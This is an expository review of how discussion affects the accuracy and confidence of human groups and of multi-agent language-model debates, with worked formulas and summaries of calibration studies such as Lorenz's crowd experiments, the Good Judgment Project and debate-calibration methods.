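In a US government forecasting tournament that began in 2011, a project led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers had more than 2,000 people forecast political events. Teams and prediction markets systematically outperformed the average forecasts of people working alone. Team members could share their research on a question, though belonging to a team may also have made them work harder.

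Groups often fail to share facts that only some members know. In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus gave group members partly different facts about candidates in an election. The discussions focused on the facts everyone already had, so groups often failed to choose the candidate whom the combined facts favored.

Copies of one model given the same prompt have the same information. Different models have partly different information because their training differs, but many of their errors coincide. Agents that search separately or hold different documents have the most distinct information, but it still has to be used well. In Bridgewater's forecasting system, a supervisor that read all ten agents' separate research did worse than the plain average of their forecasts.

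Feedback should also include reasons. If a Delphi summary contained only numbers, the two doctors would see that they agreed on 0.9, and neither would see a need to revise. If it also included the scan and the blood test, both would know that they had separate evidence and could raise their estimates.

The experiments offer only limited support for this argument. Graefe and Armstrong suspect that their prediction markets did poorly because traders could not explain their trades, but markets differ from Delphi in many other ways. In Seaver's study, more freedom to explain and discuss made no significant difference. In early RAND experiments, giving members the reasons behind unusual estimates, in addition to the medians and ranges, brought no further improvement. All of these studies used general-knowledge questions, on which a member may have little more than a hunch to report.

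Most debates among language models meet this condition, because agents read one another's full responses. However, the evidence on conformity shows that agents often adopt the conclusions in those responses without checking the reasons.

A third condition concerns who changes their mind. Suppose every member sees the group's average x̄, and member i, who first estimated xᵢ, moves a share sᵢ of the way towards it. Averaging the revised estimates gives

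change in the group's average = mean of sᵢ(x̄ − xᵢ) = −cov(sᵢ, xᵢ)

If everyone moves the same share of the way toward the group average, the covariance is zero and the average does not change. It changes only when people on one side of it move a smaller share of the way than people on the other.

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. Their estimates are 90, 140 and 160, so the average is 130. If all three move halfway to 130, they end at 110, 135 and 145, and the average is still 130. If the most accurate member stays at 90 and the others move halfway, the average improves to about 123. If the least accurate member stays at 160 and the others move halfway, it worsens to 135.

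Interaction can thus improve an average even when nobody offers new reasons, provided that better-informed people are more stubborn. People's stubbornness depends partly on their confidence. When one member of a group in Seaver's study disagreed with the other three about the answer, 68% of those who were less sure than their opponents switched, compared with 20% of those who were more sure. This pattern helps a group only to the extent that its more confident members are more often right.

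Models meet this condition on only some questions. In the earlier study of 20 agents, debaters corrected wrong answers more readily than they abandoned right ones on school mathematics problems, but the reverse was true on questions that invite misconceptions. Stated confidence is unlikely to help much, because agents that adopted a peer's bare answer had been almost as confident beforehand as those that did not.

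### What makes interaction lose

When members share a bias, neither averaging nor discussion will remove it unless someone has a reason to question it. Members of Seaver's groups underestimated percentages more often than they overestimated, and the pooled distributions had the same error before and after interaction. Interaction adds the danger that members take agreement as confirmation. When all four members initially chose the same answer, 58% of their probabilities became more extreme after interaction and 5% became less extreme. Since their opinions contained little independent evidence, such large revisions were probably unjustified.

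Panels of language models are at least as vulnerable to this problem, because even models from different developers share many misconceptions. An agent that becomes more confident because a copy of itself agrees makes the same mistake as Seaver's students.

Delphi uses anonymity to counter dominance, but Seaver notes that anonymity also hides who supplied a piece of information, which can be a good guide to its value. Laboratory studies probably understate the harm that dominance does in real meetings. Graefe and Armstrong point out that their student groups had no hierarchy, which favored free discussion, and that they would expect free discussion to do worse in a hierarchical organization.

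Copies of a model have no rank or reputation, so panels of copies mostly avoid dominance based on status. An agent can still have too much influence because of its place in the procedure. In a chain, for example, the first agent's mistake can spread to every later agent. In panels of different models, removing the models' names has the same drawback as anonymity among people, because a weak agent loses a reason to defer to a stronger one.

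Feedback can also only pull members towards the middle. By the covariance formula, an equal pull shrinks the spread of judgments but leaves their average unchanged, so the group looks more certain without being more accurate. Seaver reviewed the RAND experiments and concluded that judgments converged much more than their improvement in accuracy justified. In Seaver's own groups, the standard deviation of members' judgments fell by about a quarter after Delphi and nominal group discussion, and by about half when members had to reach a consensus.

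Panels of models often converge in this way, as in Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware panels and in debates where dissenters join the majority.

### Who sees whom

The shape of the network affects two of these conditions, dominance and who changes their mind. In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola put online participants in networks of 40 and had them make numerical estimates and revise them twice. Before each revision, participants saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to. Everyone had the same number of connections in the decentralized networks, while everyone in the centralized ones saw the estimate of one central person. Control groups revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's.

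Estimates became more similar in both kinds of network, but only the decentralized groups became reliably more accurate. Participants who started closer to the truth revised less, so they pulled the average toward it, as in the numerical example above. Centralized groups improved if the central person's estimate was on the same side of the group's average as the truth, and otherwise tended to get worse.

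Debate among models is usually decentralized, because every agent reads every other agent's responses. This meets the condition in Becker and colleagues' result that a designer controls. The other condition, that accurate members revise less, depends on the models and the questions. On questions where agents abandon right answers more readily than wrong ones, a decentralized network would spread the error just as evenly.

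Joaquin Navajas and colleagues found in 2018 that discussion in small, separate groups can make a crowd's average answer more accurate. At a live event, 5,180 people first answered general-knowledge questions alone, including one about the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then discussed some of the questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer to each. The average of the agreed answers from four groups, or 20 people, was more accurate than the average of all 5,180 first answers.

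This is possible because a very large crowd has almost no random error left to average away. If individual estimates have a bias b and a variance σ², and the errors are otherwise independent, the expected squared error of an average of n estimates is

b² + σ² / n

Suppose individuals have a bias of 20 and a standard deviation of 60. The average of 5,180 of them has a typical error of about 20, nearly all of it bias. If discussion cuts the bias to 10 and the standard deviation to 30, the average of four groups has a typical error of √(100 + 225), or about 18. Four small groups can therefore be more accurate than thousands of individuals only if discussion reduces the individuals' shared bias. Keeping the groups apart prevents one group's bad argument from reaching the others, so averaging can still reduce the errors that arise within groups.

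A comparable design for language models would run several small, separate debates and pool their final answers. If all the debates used copies of one model, they would still share that model's misconceptions. Pooling the debates' answers would beat a large independent sample only if discussion corrected some of those misconceptions. This is plausible where agents can check one another's steps, as in the logic puzzles described earlier. It is much less likely on questions like those in TruthfulQA, where the agents tended to spread misconceptions.

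## What discussion does to human confidence

After Seaver's groups interacted, their probabilities became more extreme, although their pooled scores hardly changed. Extra confidence doesn't harm calibration if accuracy rises with it, or if the group was underconfident to begin with. Later researchers measured confidence in settings from short laboratory conversations to forecasting teams that worked together for months, and their results are as mixed as those for language models.

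### Talking, explaining and agreeing

In 1995, Chip Heath and Richard Gonzalez published three studies of people who talked a question over with others and then decided alone. Participants who predicted sports results became more confident after talking but no more accurate, and neither their calibration nor their resolution improved. Others discussed dilemmas about taking risks and often kept their original choice even when all their partners disagreed, which is odd if people talk to gather evidence. In the third study, people who built a case for their choice without talking to anyone also became more confident. Gonzalez calls this "rationale construction", meaning that having to explain a choice raises confidence in it.

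The third study suggests that arguing a case can raise confidence even if nobody answers. It is a human version of the control missing from Prasad and Nguyen's debates between models.

In 1995, Scott Plous asked people to answer general-knowledge questions with a range they were 90% sure contained the true value. He compared ranges set by groups after discussion with pools of ranges that people had set separately. The groups that discussed the questions remained overconfident, while the pooled ranges came closer to containing the true value 90% of the time.

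Suppose four people each give 90% ranges that contain the true value only half the time. One way to pool their ranges is to take the lowest low value and the highest high value. The pooled range can miss only if all four people miss, so it contains the true value at least about 94% of the time if their misses are independent. If discussion first brings all four to the same range, and that range is no better than the ones they started with, the pooled range contains the true value only half the time. Pooling improves calibration here because the four ranges differ, but it also gives a much less precise answer.

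Unearned confidence can also make people less accurate later. The Association for Psychological Science's *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One* summarizes an experiment by Julia Minson in which pairs who estimated together were at first more accurate than people working alone. Both groups then saw other people's estimates and could revise their own. The pairs made too little use of those estimates and lost their advantage.

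### Confidence without conversation

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, ran an experiment without conversation. They divided 144 students into groups of twelve, seated them in separate cubicles, and asked six questions about Swiss geography, population and crime, such as how many murders the authorities registered in 2006 (the answer was 198). Each student answered each question five times. Between answers, students saw the group's average, everyone's estimates, or nothing, depending on the condition. They earned money for accurate answers in every round and nothing for agreeing. After the first and last answers, they privately rated their certainty from 1 to 6.

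Lorenz and colleagues found that letting students see others' estimates greatly reduced the spread within groups but did not significantly reduce the error of the group's average. It also left the true value nearer the edge of the group's estimates. They measured this by counting the estimates on each side of the true value and taking the smaller number, which can be at most six in a group of twelve. That number was about one lower than in the control condition, where students saw nothing. The students' certainty also rose significantly more when they saw others' estimates than in the control condition.

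The group's error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average, but this was partly luck. The researchers used the geometric mean as the group's answer because it gives large guesses less weight, while a few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary average far above the truth. For the population density of Switzerland, which was 184 people per square kilometer, the first estimates had an ordinary average of 2,644 and a geometric mean of 132. Showing students the inflated average therefore raised the group's answer toward the truth.

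Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the students' individual estimates had improved, and so had their payments. If so, some of their extra confidence was justified. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that this improvement was to be expected. The identity given earlier for probability forecasts implies that individual estimates improve if their spread falls and their average stays the same.

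Both sides are right, but about different quantities. Suppose a group's average is 10 away from the truth and its members' estimates have a standard deviation of 30. The typical individual error is √(100 + 900), or about 32. If discussion reduces the standard deviation to 10 without moving the average, the typical error drops to √(100 + 100), or about 14. Each member now has good reason to be more confident. But the group's answer is no better, and it is now a full standard deviation from the truth instead of a third of one. Anyone who reads the spread of opinion as the group's uncertainty will trust the answer too much.

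The group's answer matters more for a comparison with pooling, because a pool has the average from the start. But the ratings can show only that the students themselves became more confident, not whether they became overconfident, because a certainty of 5 out of 6 does not correspond to any particular rate of being right.

*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024), a reanalysis of six published experiments including this one, supports Farrell on individuals. It examined 2,236 trials in which a group answered a question before and after exchange. The spread of estimates fell in 90% of them. In those trials, individuals' squared error improved relative to the group average's by a mean of 0.64 times the original variance. People who revised their estimates in decentralized networks or open discussion were likely to improve even when their group's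 average got worse. In networks built around one central person, they did no better than chance when the group got worse. Pilgrim and Becker did not analyze confidence, so they leave open whether it rose more than these gains justified.

### Forecasting teams

The best results for discussion come from the Good Judgment Project, the team led by Tetlock and Mellers in the US forecasting tournament. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned people to work alone, alone but able to see how others' forecasts were distributed, or in an online team of up to 25. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the teams simply attracted better forecasters.

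The table gives average Brier scores for people without training in forecasting, at different points while a question was open. The project added up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice what they would be under the formula used so far.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
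| Year 1, team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

Seeing others' forecasts without discussing them helped these forecasters only a little. In the first year, teams initially did about as well as people who only saw others' forecasts, then did better as the weeks passed and there was more news to share. Mellers and colleagues report that teamwork improved both calibration and resolution. If so, it gave forecasters better information and also helped them match their confidence to their accuracy.

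*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) tracked confidence in 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made over three years of the project. As information came in, confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. Overconfidence averaged 3% overall and 1% among team members who had also had about an hour of training in probability. Teams were slightly better calibrated than individuals, but Moore and colleagues credit training with reducing overconfidence and teamwork mainly with improving accuracy.

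These figures compare team members with people who forecast alone, not with a pool of separate forecasts, so averaging alone might have produced some of the teams' advantage. Seeing others' forecasts helped only a little, which suggests that averaging does not explain all of the advantage, but people may not make full use of a crowd's forecasts when they see them.

The teams also had advantages that laboratory groups lack. Questions stayed open for an average of 102 days, during which members could look for evidence and post it. Members never had to agree. They could see their Brier scores on leader boards, and they received extra instruction in weighing evidence and criticizing one another constructively. The experiment tested discussion together with all these advantages.

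### Estimate, discuss, estimate again

IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a procedure designed to gain the benefits of discussion without the pressure to agree. It follows the steps of the nominal group technique, except that participants see one another's first estimates without names attached.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, used this protocol to predict conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a coral-eating starfish. Fifty-eight people in eight groups completed both rounds, and the researchers could score 13 questions. Participants gave a range with each estimate, and the researchers rescaled these ranges to 80% confidence. The typical group's averaged range contained the true value 69% of the time before discussion and 77% afterwards, and the ranges became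 no wider.

The study compared the groups' answers after discussion with their own first answers, so it directly tests discussion against an independent pool. However, it had no control group that revised without discussion, as Hemming and colleagues acknowledge. A second look at the questions might have produced the same gain. The facilitator also clarified two ambiguous questions between rounds, and the pooled first answers might have been better too if the questions had been clearer from the start.

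The gain from 69% to 77% is also small, because with 13 questions it amounts to one more true value inside the range. Four groups gained one, one group lost one, and three did not change. Even a perfectly calibrated group would capture nine or fewer of 13 values about a quarter of the time, so the groups may have had little overconfidence to correct. The averaged ranges of all 58 people captured 69% of the true values in both rounds.

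This result looks much better than that of Seaver's experiment, in which pooled distributions became far too narrow after interaction. Part of the difference comes from how the two studies pooled. Suppose one person's range is 10 to 20 and another's is 30 to 40. Averaging the two people's distributions, as Seaver did, spreads the pool's probability from 10 to 40. Averaging the ends of their ranges, as Hemming and colleagues did, gives 20 to 30. If the two people talk and both settle on 20 to 30, Seaver's pool narrows by two thirds while the other stays the same. Averaging the ends ignores their disagreement from the start, so convergence cannot narrow the result. People in the reef study also changed little, typically revising their best estimate on only three of the 13 questions.

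Confidence did rise in a larger study of IDEA. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues analyzed yes-or-no forecasts by 150 participants in the US tournament, who gave a probability with a lower and an upper bound. After discussion, most participants had better Brier scores and narrower bounds. This study also had no comparison group that revised without discussion. It is also hard to tell whether the narrower bounds were justified, because the true probability of a single event is never observed, so we can't count how often the bounds contained it.

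Two further results suggest that the rise in confidence did not depend on what people learned. Among participants who had answered at least 20 questions, those with narrower bounds were not significantly more accurate or better calibrated. Those who posted more comments and links had better Brier scores, but their bounds were not significantly narrower. The researchers suspect that people became more confident because they saw others' ranges, and that the discussion itself contributed little. Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) found that the procedure performed well against both an equally weighted pool and a prediction market, but this is evidence about the forecasts, not the bounds.

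Seeing others' answers and explaining one's own therefore seem to be separate sources of confidence. Lorenz's students became more confident without explaining their answers, and the people in Heath and Gonzalez's third study did so without hearing from anyone else. Language models in a debate normally see each other's answers and explain their own.

### When confident members should lead

In 2021, Ike Silver, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock published an analysis of 969 face-to-face discussions in which 211 teams considered numerical questions on topics such as distances, historical dates and stock prices. Participants nearly always expected discussion to make their answers more accurate. The answers after discussion were sometimes more accurate and sometimes less accurate than the average of the team's first estimates. Discussion was more likely to help if the more accurate members had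 also been the more confident ones beforehand. Silver and colleagues attribute this to groups listening to their most confident members.

They call this condition collective calibration, but in this report's terms it is a form of discrimination, because it depends on whether confidence ranks the members correctly on a given question.

Suppose three people answer yes-or-no questions independently. One always reports 90% confidence and the others 60%, and after discussion everyone adopts the first person's answer and confidence. In an informed group, each person's initial confidence matches how often they are right. In a bold group, all three are right 60% of the time, even though the first reports 90% confidence.

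| | Informed group | Bold group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each member | 90%, 60%, 60% | 60%, 60%, 60% |
| Accuracy of an independent vote | 79% | 65% |
| Accuracy after discussion | 90% | 60% |
| Confidence after discussion | 90% | 90% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 30 points |

Discussion improves the informed group's answers and leaves the group perfectly calibrated, but it makes the bold group less accurate than a vote and badly overconfident. Both groups end up unanimous with 90% confidence, so nobody could tell from the final answers which group was which.

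The informed group did not need the discussion, though, because collecting the three answers separately and picking the most confident one would also have been right 90% of the time. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, tested this rule on pairs of people who never interacted. Taking the more confident member's answer did better than the better member of the pair on questions that most people got right, but worse than the worse member on questions that most people got wrong. This happened because people were more confident in answers that more people shared, whether or not those answers were right. In later experiments, letting real pairs talk increased both the gain and the loss.

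Confident members are therefore most likely to mislead a group on questions that involve a common misconception, where a majority vote already fails. A group that does well on ordinary questions may still do badly on these.

Following an accurate member can also go too far. If the truth is 100 and three people estimate 80, 110 and 125, their average is 105. The most accurate member is 10 away, so a group that adopts that person's answer doubles its error. Pilgrim and Becker show that this can happen whenever influence becomes too concentrated. (They use "calibration" for the correlation between members' accuracy and their influence, which is different again from its meaning here.)

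Discussion may be useful practice for later independent judgments. People are usually poor at judging their own competence, and weighting their estimates by their self-ratings is less accurate than taking a simple average. *Group Discussions Improve Competence Calibration* describes an experiment in which people first discussed unrelated problems in groups. Their self-ratings then tracked their accuracy better, and weighting estimates by those ratings produced more accurate pooled estimates.

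### How far the comparison with models goes

People in groups want others to like them, protect their status, and avoid arguments with their superiors. Language models may lack these social motives, but discussion could still affect them in the same way. The students in Lorenz's experiment were anonymous and were paid only for accuracy, yet they still converged and became more confident. A model trained on human writing and human preferences could have acquired similar habits without the motives behind them.

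People also bring separate experience to a discussion, while copies of a model share their training. Agreement between two strangers can therefore justify a larger increase in confidence than agreement between two copies. The forecasting teams' advantage grew as members gathered and shared news over several weeks, which copies answering from the same prompt cannot do.

The condition that Silver and colleagues identified is harder for copies to meet. In a human team, one member may know geography and another history, and each may know which subject they are better at. Copies have no lasting differences in knowledge, so one deserves more confidence than another only when its reasoning went better by chance on that run. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared right and wrong answers to the same question and found that models detect this only weakly. In a mixed panel, one model may have more knowledge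 than the others, but its confidence helps only if it is higher on the questions where that model is right and its peers are wrong.

The human forecasters also had months of feedback from their scores, so they could notice that they had been too confident and adjust. A model in a typical debate has no record of how often it was right when it said it was 95% confident, and another round of discussion does not provide one.

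## Ways to keep a debate's confidence calibrated

Plain debate does nothing to make the agents' first answers differ, gives them little guidance on how far to trust a peer, and doesn't specify how to turn the final answers into a confidence estimate. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* argues that human discussion works partly because people start from different views and can tell how sure the others are, and that debate among copies of one model usually lacks both. On this view, the problem is the procedure, and a better one could keep the benefits of interaction without the false agreement.

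Some researchers have changed what the agents do, and others the formula for the final confidence. Several of these changes lower ECE substantially, but none of the main comparisons included an independent pool with as much computation as the competing method.

### Arguing for and against each answer

Yang, Rajagopal and colleagues proposed an early fix, called Collaborative Calibration, in *Confidence Calibration and Rationalization for LLMs via Multi-Agent Deliberation* (2024). Six agents running on three models first answer a question separately. Their approaches include reasoning step by step, writing a program and recalling background knowledge, and the mix depends on which approaches did best on practice questions. A judge model then groups the answers that mean the same thing.

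Six new agents, all running on GPT-3.5, then take over. The program assigns each one an answer to defend, in proportion to the first votes. The agents rate one another's arguments, using a web search to check doubtful premises. Each agent then reads one argument for its answer, one against it, and the number of agents on each side. It chooses a final answer, explains whether its confidence should change, and only then gives a new confidence. The panel reports the majority answer and the average confidence.

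The closest baseline was a pool of six GPT-3.5 samples, whose confidence combined agreement with stated confidence.

| Task | ECE, six samples | ECE, after debate | Brier, six samples | Brier, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.657 | 0.086 | 0.620 | 0.213 |
| Reasoning about dates | 0.092 | 0.055 | 0.162 | 0.130 |
| Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.098 | 0.126 |
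| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.094 | 0.129 |
| Business ethics | 0.141 | 0.132 | 0.201 | 0.203 |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The debate had a lower ECE on five of the six tasks but a worse Brier score on four. On the ambiguous and science questions, its confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but its Brier score was about 0.03 higher. The debate either answered fewer of these questions correctly or gave confidence scores that distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well.

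The large gain on GSM8K probably has little to do with debate. An overconfident pool with an ECE of 0.657 can have answered at most about a third of the problems correctly. The debate started from agents that reasoned step by step or wrote programs, so its first answers were much better.

Yang and colleagues also isolated the effect of the discussion stage by comparing confidence before and after it on TriviaQA. Discussion lowered both ECE and the Brier score. But on the same task, six plain samples had a lower ECE and Brier score than the finished debate. The full procedure takes about 36 model calls per question, not counting searches, so a pool using the same number of calls would have had roughly six times as many samples.

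*Refine and Align* adapts the same two stages to questions about images. Four small vision-language models give the first answers, each with a different prompting style, and then agents running on Phi-4, one of the four, argue and revise. Confidence comes from token probabilities instead of the agents' own statements. Compared with a single Gemma 3 model, the debate lowered ECE from 0.396 to 0.270 on science questions and from 0.375 to 0.146 on yes-or-no questions about medical scans.

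But Gemma was the worst calibrated of the four models on the scans, where Phi-4 alone had an ECE of 0.134, slightly better than the debate. On the science questions, the debate beat all four models. The study has no pooled baseline, although its first stage produces the four independent answers and confidences needed for one.

The researchers also fine-tuned the agents to be better calibrated before they debated. For each training question, let p be the probability that a model gives to the right answer and m the probability it gives to its favorite answer. Part of the training penalty is

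p(1 − m) + (1 − p)m

A model that puts 0.95 on the right answer gets a penalty of 0.095, while one that puts 0.90 on a wrong answer and 0.05 on the right one gets 0.86, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties. Fine-tuning with this penalty and a standard one called focal loss gave Gemma alone an ECE of 0.058 on the science questions. A debate among agents trained this way had an ECE of 0.055, so debate barely improved calibration there. Debate helped more on the scans, where the ECE was 0.137 for Gemma alone and 0.098 for the debate. But recalibrating the debate among agents that had not been fine-tuned brought its ECE on the scans down to 0.041, lower than any of the fine-tuned versions.

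### Sharing confidence during the debate

In an ordinary debate, an agent that is guessing may sound like one that knows the answer. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, attached a confidence score to every message. GPT-4o-mini debated with either Llama-3.1-70B or Phi-4. The score was either a number from 0 to 100 that the model stated or the average probability of the words in its answer. They recalibrated each score before showing it to the other agent and prompted the agents to pay special attention to the scores. Each agent first answered alone, and then the two took turns for two rounds. If they still disagreed, the system used the more confident agent's answer.

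Sharing confidence raised accuracy on most tasks. When GPT-4o-mini debated Phi-4 using recalibrated token probabilities, accuracy rose from 80.5% to 83.5% on MMLU and from 73.8% to 77.7% on BIG-Bench Hard. Some of this gain could come from how ties were broken, since the plain debate settled disagreements at random. But the agents' own final answers, which tie-breaking doesn't affect, improved too. Llama's accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, for example, was 69.3% after a plain debate and 75.1% after one with shared confidence.

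Recalibration could matter more in a debate between different models than among copies of one model, because different models may use different confidence scales. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, and the other is right 80% of the time when it reports 80%. Without recalibration, choosing the answer with the higher reported confidence means choosing the one less likely to be right.

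Recalibrating the scores did not consistently raise accuracy. Lin and Hooi compared each recalibration method with raw scores in sixteen settings, covering two pairs of models, four benchmarks and two kinds of confidence. Platt scaling raised accuracy in twelve settings, lowered it in three and made no difference in one. Histogram binning lowered it in eleven. They found that in one of the poor results, binning had lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores so much that Phi-4 outranked it even when GPT-4o-mini was right.

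The confidence scores also became less useful after the agents talked. Lin and Hooi looked at MMLU questions on which only one of GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4 was right, and counted how often the correct agent had the higher score. With Platt scaling, it did in 67% of cases before the exchange and 57% after one round. With raw token probabilities, the figure fell from 61% to 27%. Some decline is natural, because the agents had already settled the easier disagreements. But 27% of 99 cases is far below chance, and a system that followed the more confident agent at that point would mostly choose wrong answers on these questions.

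Lin and Hooi did not compare their method with pooled independent samples, only with single answers and other kinds of debate. Their main results concern accuracy and agreement, so they do not show whether the final confidence was calibrated.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* goes further and trains agents both to state their confidence and to use that of their peers. The reward for stating a confidence w is proportional to

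z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w)

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model does best on average under this rule by reporting its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, reporting 0.7 earns −0.61 on average and reporting 0.9 earns −0.76. This matters because, as in human groups, listening to confident members helps only when they are more often right. A second reward, for being right after reading the other agents' answers and scores, teaches agents when to give way.

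The procedure also makes the starting answers more varied by sampling ten answers from one model and keeping five that include as many different answers as possible. This raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91% for a Qwen model and from 74% to 90% for a Llama model.

With both changes, debate beat a plain vote of five on all six benchmarks for both models, by an average of 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. Plain debate lost to the same vote in nine of the twelve comparisons. The confidence reward seems to have helped, since agents trained only to give correct answers did worse in eleven of the twelve.

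That is the best evidence among these studies that changing the procedure can turn debate's losses into gains, but the vote it was compared with was a weak baseline. The debate used about 30 responses per question from a specially trained model, while the vote used five from the original model. A vote among 30 samples from the trained model might have done as well. The main results are again accuracies, so they show that trained confidence helped the agents choose answers, but not how well that confidence matched their accuracy.

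Choosing varied starting answers for a debate can lower the leading answer's vote share. Suppose eight of the ten samples give answer A, one gives B and one gives C, so A's share is 0.8. If the five answers chosen for variety are three As, one B and one C, A's share falls to 0.6. A confidence estimate based on the first votes should therefore use all ten samples.

### Checking each answer without a discussion

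Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, reports one of the largest falls in ECE, in a system whose agents never read one another's answers. Four copies of Qwen2.5-7B, prompted as specialists in different fields of medicine, answer an exam question separately and state a confidence. Each one's answer then goes through a check. The model writes four questions about the factual claims in its reasoning, answers them without seeing that reasoning, and answers them again with the reasoning in view. A program compares the wording of each pair of answers and cuts the specialist's confidence by the share of pairs that do not match:

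checked confidence = stated confidence × (1 − share of mismatched pairs)

A specialist with a stated confidence of 0.9 and one mismatch in four ends up with a confidence of 0.675. The system adds up the checked confidences for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Its final confidence depends on the scores of the specialists that chose that option and on how many of the four did so.

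The main test used 250 questions from the US medical licensing exam, selected mostly because the specialists disagreed about them.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4% | 0.90 | 0.355 | 0.574 |
| One specialist, checked | 54.4% | 0.42 | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| Four specialists pooled | 57.2% | 0.91 | 0.336 | 0.587 |
| Four specialists pooled and checked | 59.2% | 0.57 | 0.091 | 0.630 |

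Pooling alone barely lowered ECE because it combined the four specialists' stated confidences, which were inflated, so the pooled confidence was inflated too. Vote share would have been a more natural measure of confidence, and it would have been much lower than 0.91 on many of these questions because Martinez had selected them for disagreement.

The check lowered ECE mainly by reducing confidence across the board. For one specialist, confidence fell from 35 points above accuracy to 12 points below. With four specialists, average confidence ended up close to accuracy. But giving every answer a confidence of 0.57 would have produced an even lower ECE, about 0.02, so AUROC is a better test of whether the check identified the doubtful answers. With the check added to the pool, AUROC rose from 0.587 to 0.630, but with 250 questions each of these figures has a standard error of about 0.035.

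On a second exam with more recall questions, checking cut the pool's ECE from 0.433 to 0.176 but also lowered its accuracy from 46.8% to 44.0%. The check rewards consistency, but a specialist can be consistently wrong about a fact. The full system makes about sixteen times as many model calls as one specialist. Martinez notes that self-consistency with the same amount of computation is untested and might do as well.

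### Combining two agents' confidences

Elahi and colleagues change only the final calculation, not the debate. Two agents exchange their reasoning once, and the calculation can use the answers each gave before and after the exchange. Their main method first recalibrates each agent's confidences on separate questions. It then replaces an agent's old answer with its new one only if debate raised the agent's confidence, in log-odds, by more than a fitted threshold. This gives some protection against an agent that concedes without becoming more confident.

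The method then merges the two surviving answers. If they agree, it adds the agents' log-odds, as in the formula given at the start. If they disagree, it takes the more confident agent's answer and subtracts the other's log-odds:

confidence = p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

If two agents give different answers with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, the combined confidence in the first answer is 0.36 / 0.42, or 0.86. The less confident agent's disagreement lowers confidence in the other agent's answer only slightly.

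Both rules assume that the agents make mistakes independently. To see how much that assumption matters, suppose two agents answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Each always reports 80% confidence and is right on 80 of them.

| | Independent errors | Error correlation 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| They disagree | 32 | 16 | 0 |
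| Accuracy when they agree | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| Discount needed | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Adding the log-odds gives 94% in every column. This is right for the first column, 8 points too high for the second and 14 points too high for the third, where the second agent adds no evidence. Multiplying the summed log-odds by the discount in the last row gives the log-odds of the actual accuracy.

Elahi and colleagues fitted this discount separately for each combination of model pair, method and confidence type. It was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases, with a median of 0.65, the value in the middle column. At that discount, two equally confident agents who agree count as 1.3 independent ones. The drop in ECE mentioned earlier, from 0.100 to 0.055, was for token probabilities. With stated confidence, ECE fell from 0.112 to 0.063.

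Applying the discount is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 1/0.65, or about 1.5. It would correct overconfidence from any source, so a discount factor below 1 does not prove that shared evidence was the cause. Shared evidence is still the most likely explanation, because each agent's confidence was already recalibrated before merging.

The formula for disagreement assumes that one of the two agents is right, so it never gives a confidence below 50%, and no discount can fix this. But on a question with four options, two agents who disagree may well both be wrong. This may be why MMLU had the highest ECE of the five tasks after the discount, at 0.092.

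The effect on discrimination varied by task. The table gives the change in AUARC, in percentage points, compared with a single agent that never debated. Confidence here means token probabilities.

| Task | Plain debate | Debate only when the pair disagreed | Merged confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| College-level questions (MMLU) | +7.6 | +4.4 | +9.4 |
| Hate speech detection (HatEval) | +0.9 | +7.0 | +6.3 |
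| Stance detection (VAST) | −0.9 | +2.3 | +6.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | −1.6 | +7.1 | +11.0 |
| Stance detection (EZStance) | −5.3 | +1.6 | +4.6 |

As with the Brier scores given earlier, plain debate helped most on MMLU and hurt on BoolQ and both stance tasks, which ask whether a text supports or opposes something. Elahi and colleagues think these tasks leave more room for interpretation, so arguments can move agents away from the expected label. Part of the harm came from less accurate answers, since plain debate lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by 3 to 8 points on every task except MMLU, where F1 rose by 4. On hate speech, using stated confidence as the signal changed plain debate's effect on AUARC from a slight rise to a drop of 8.4 points.

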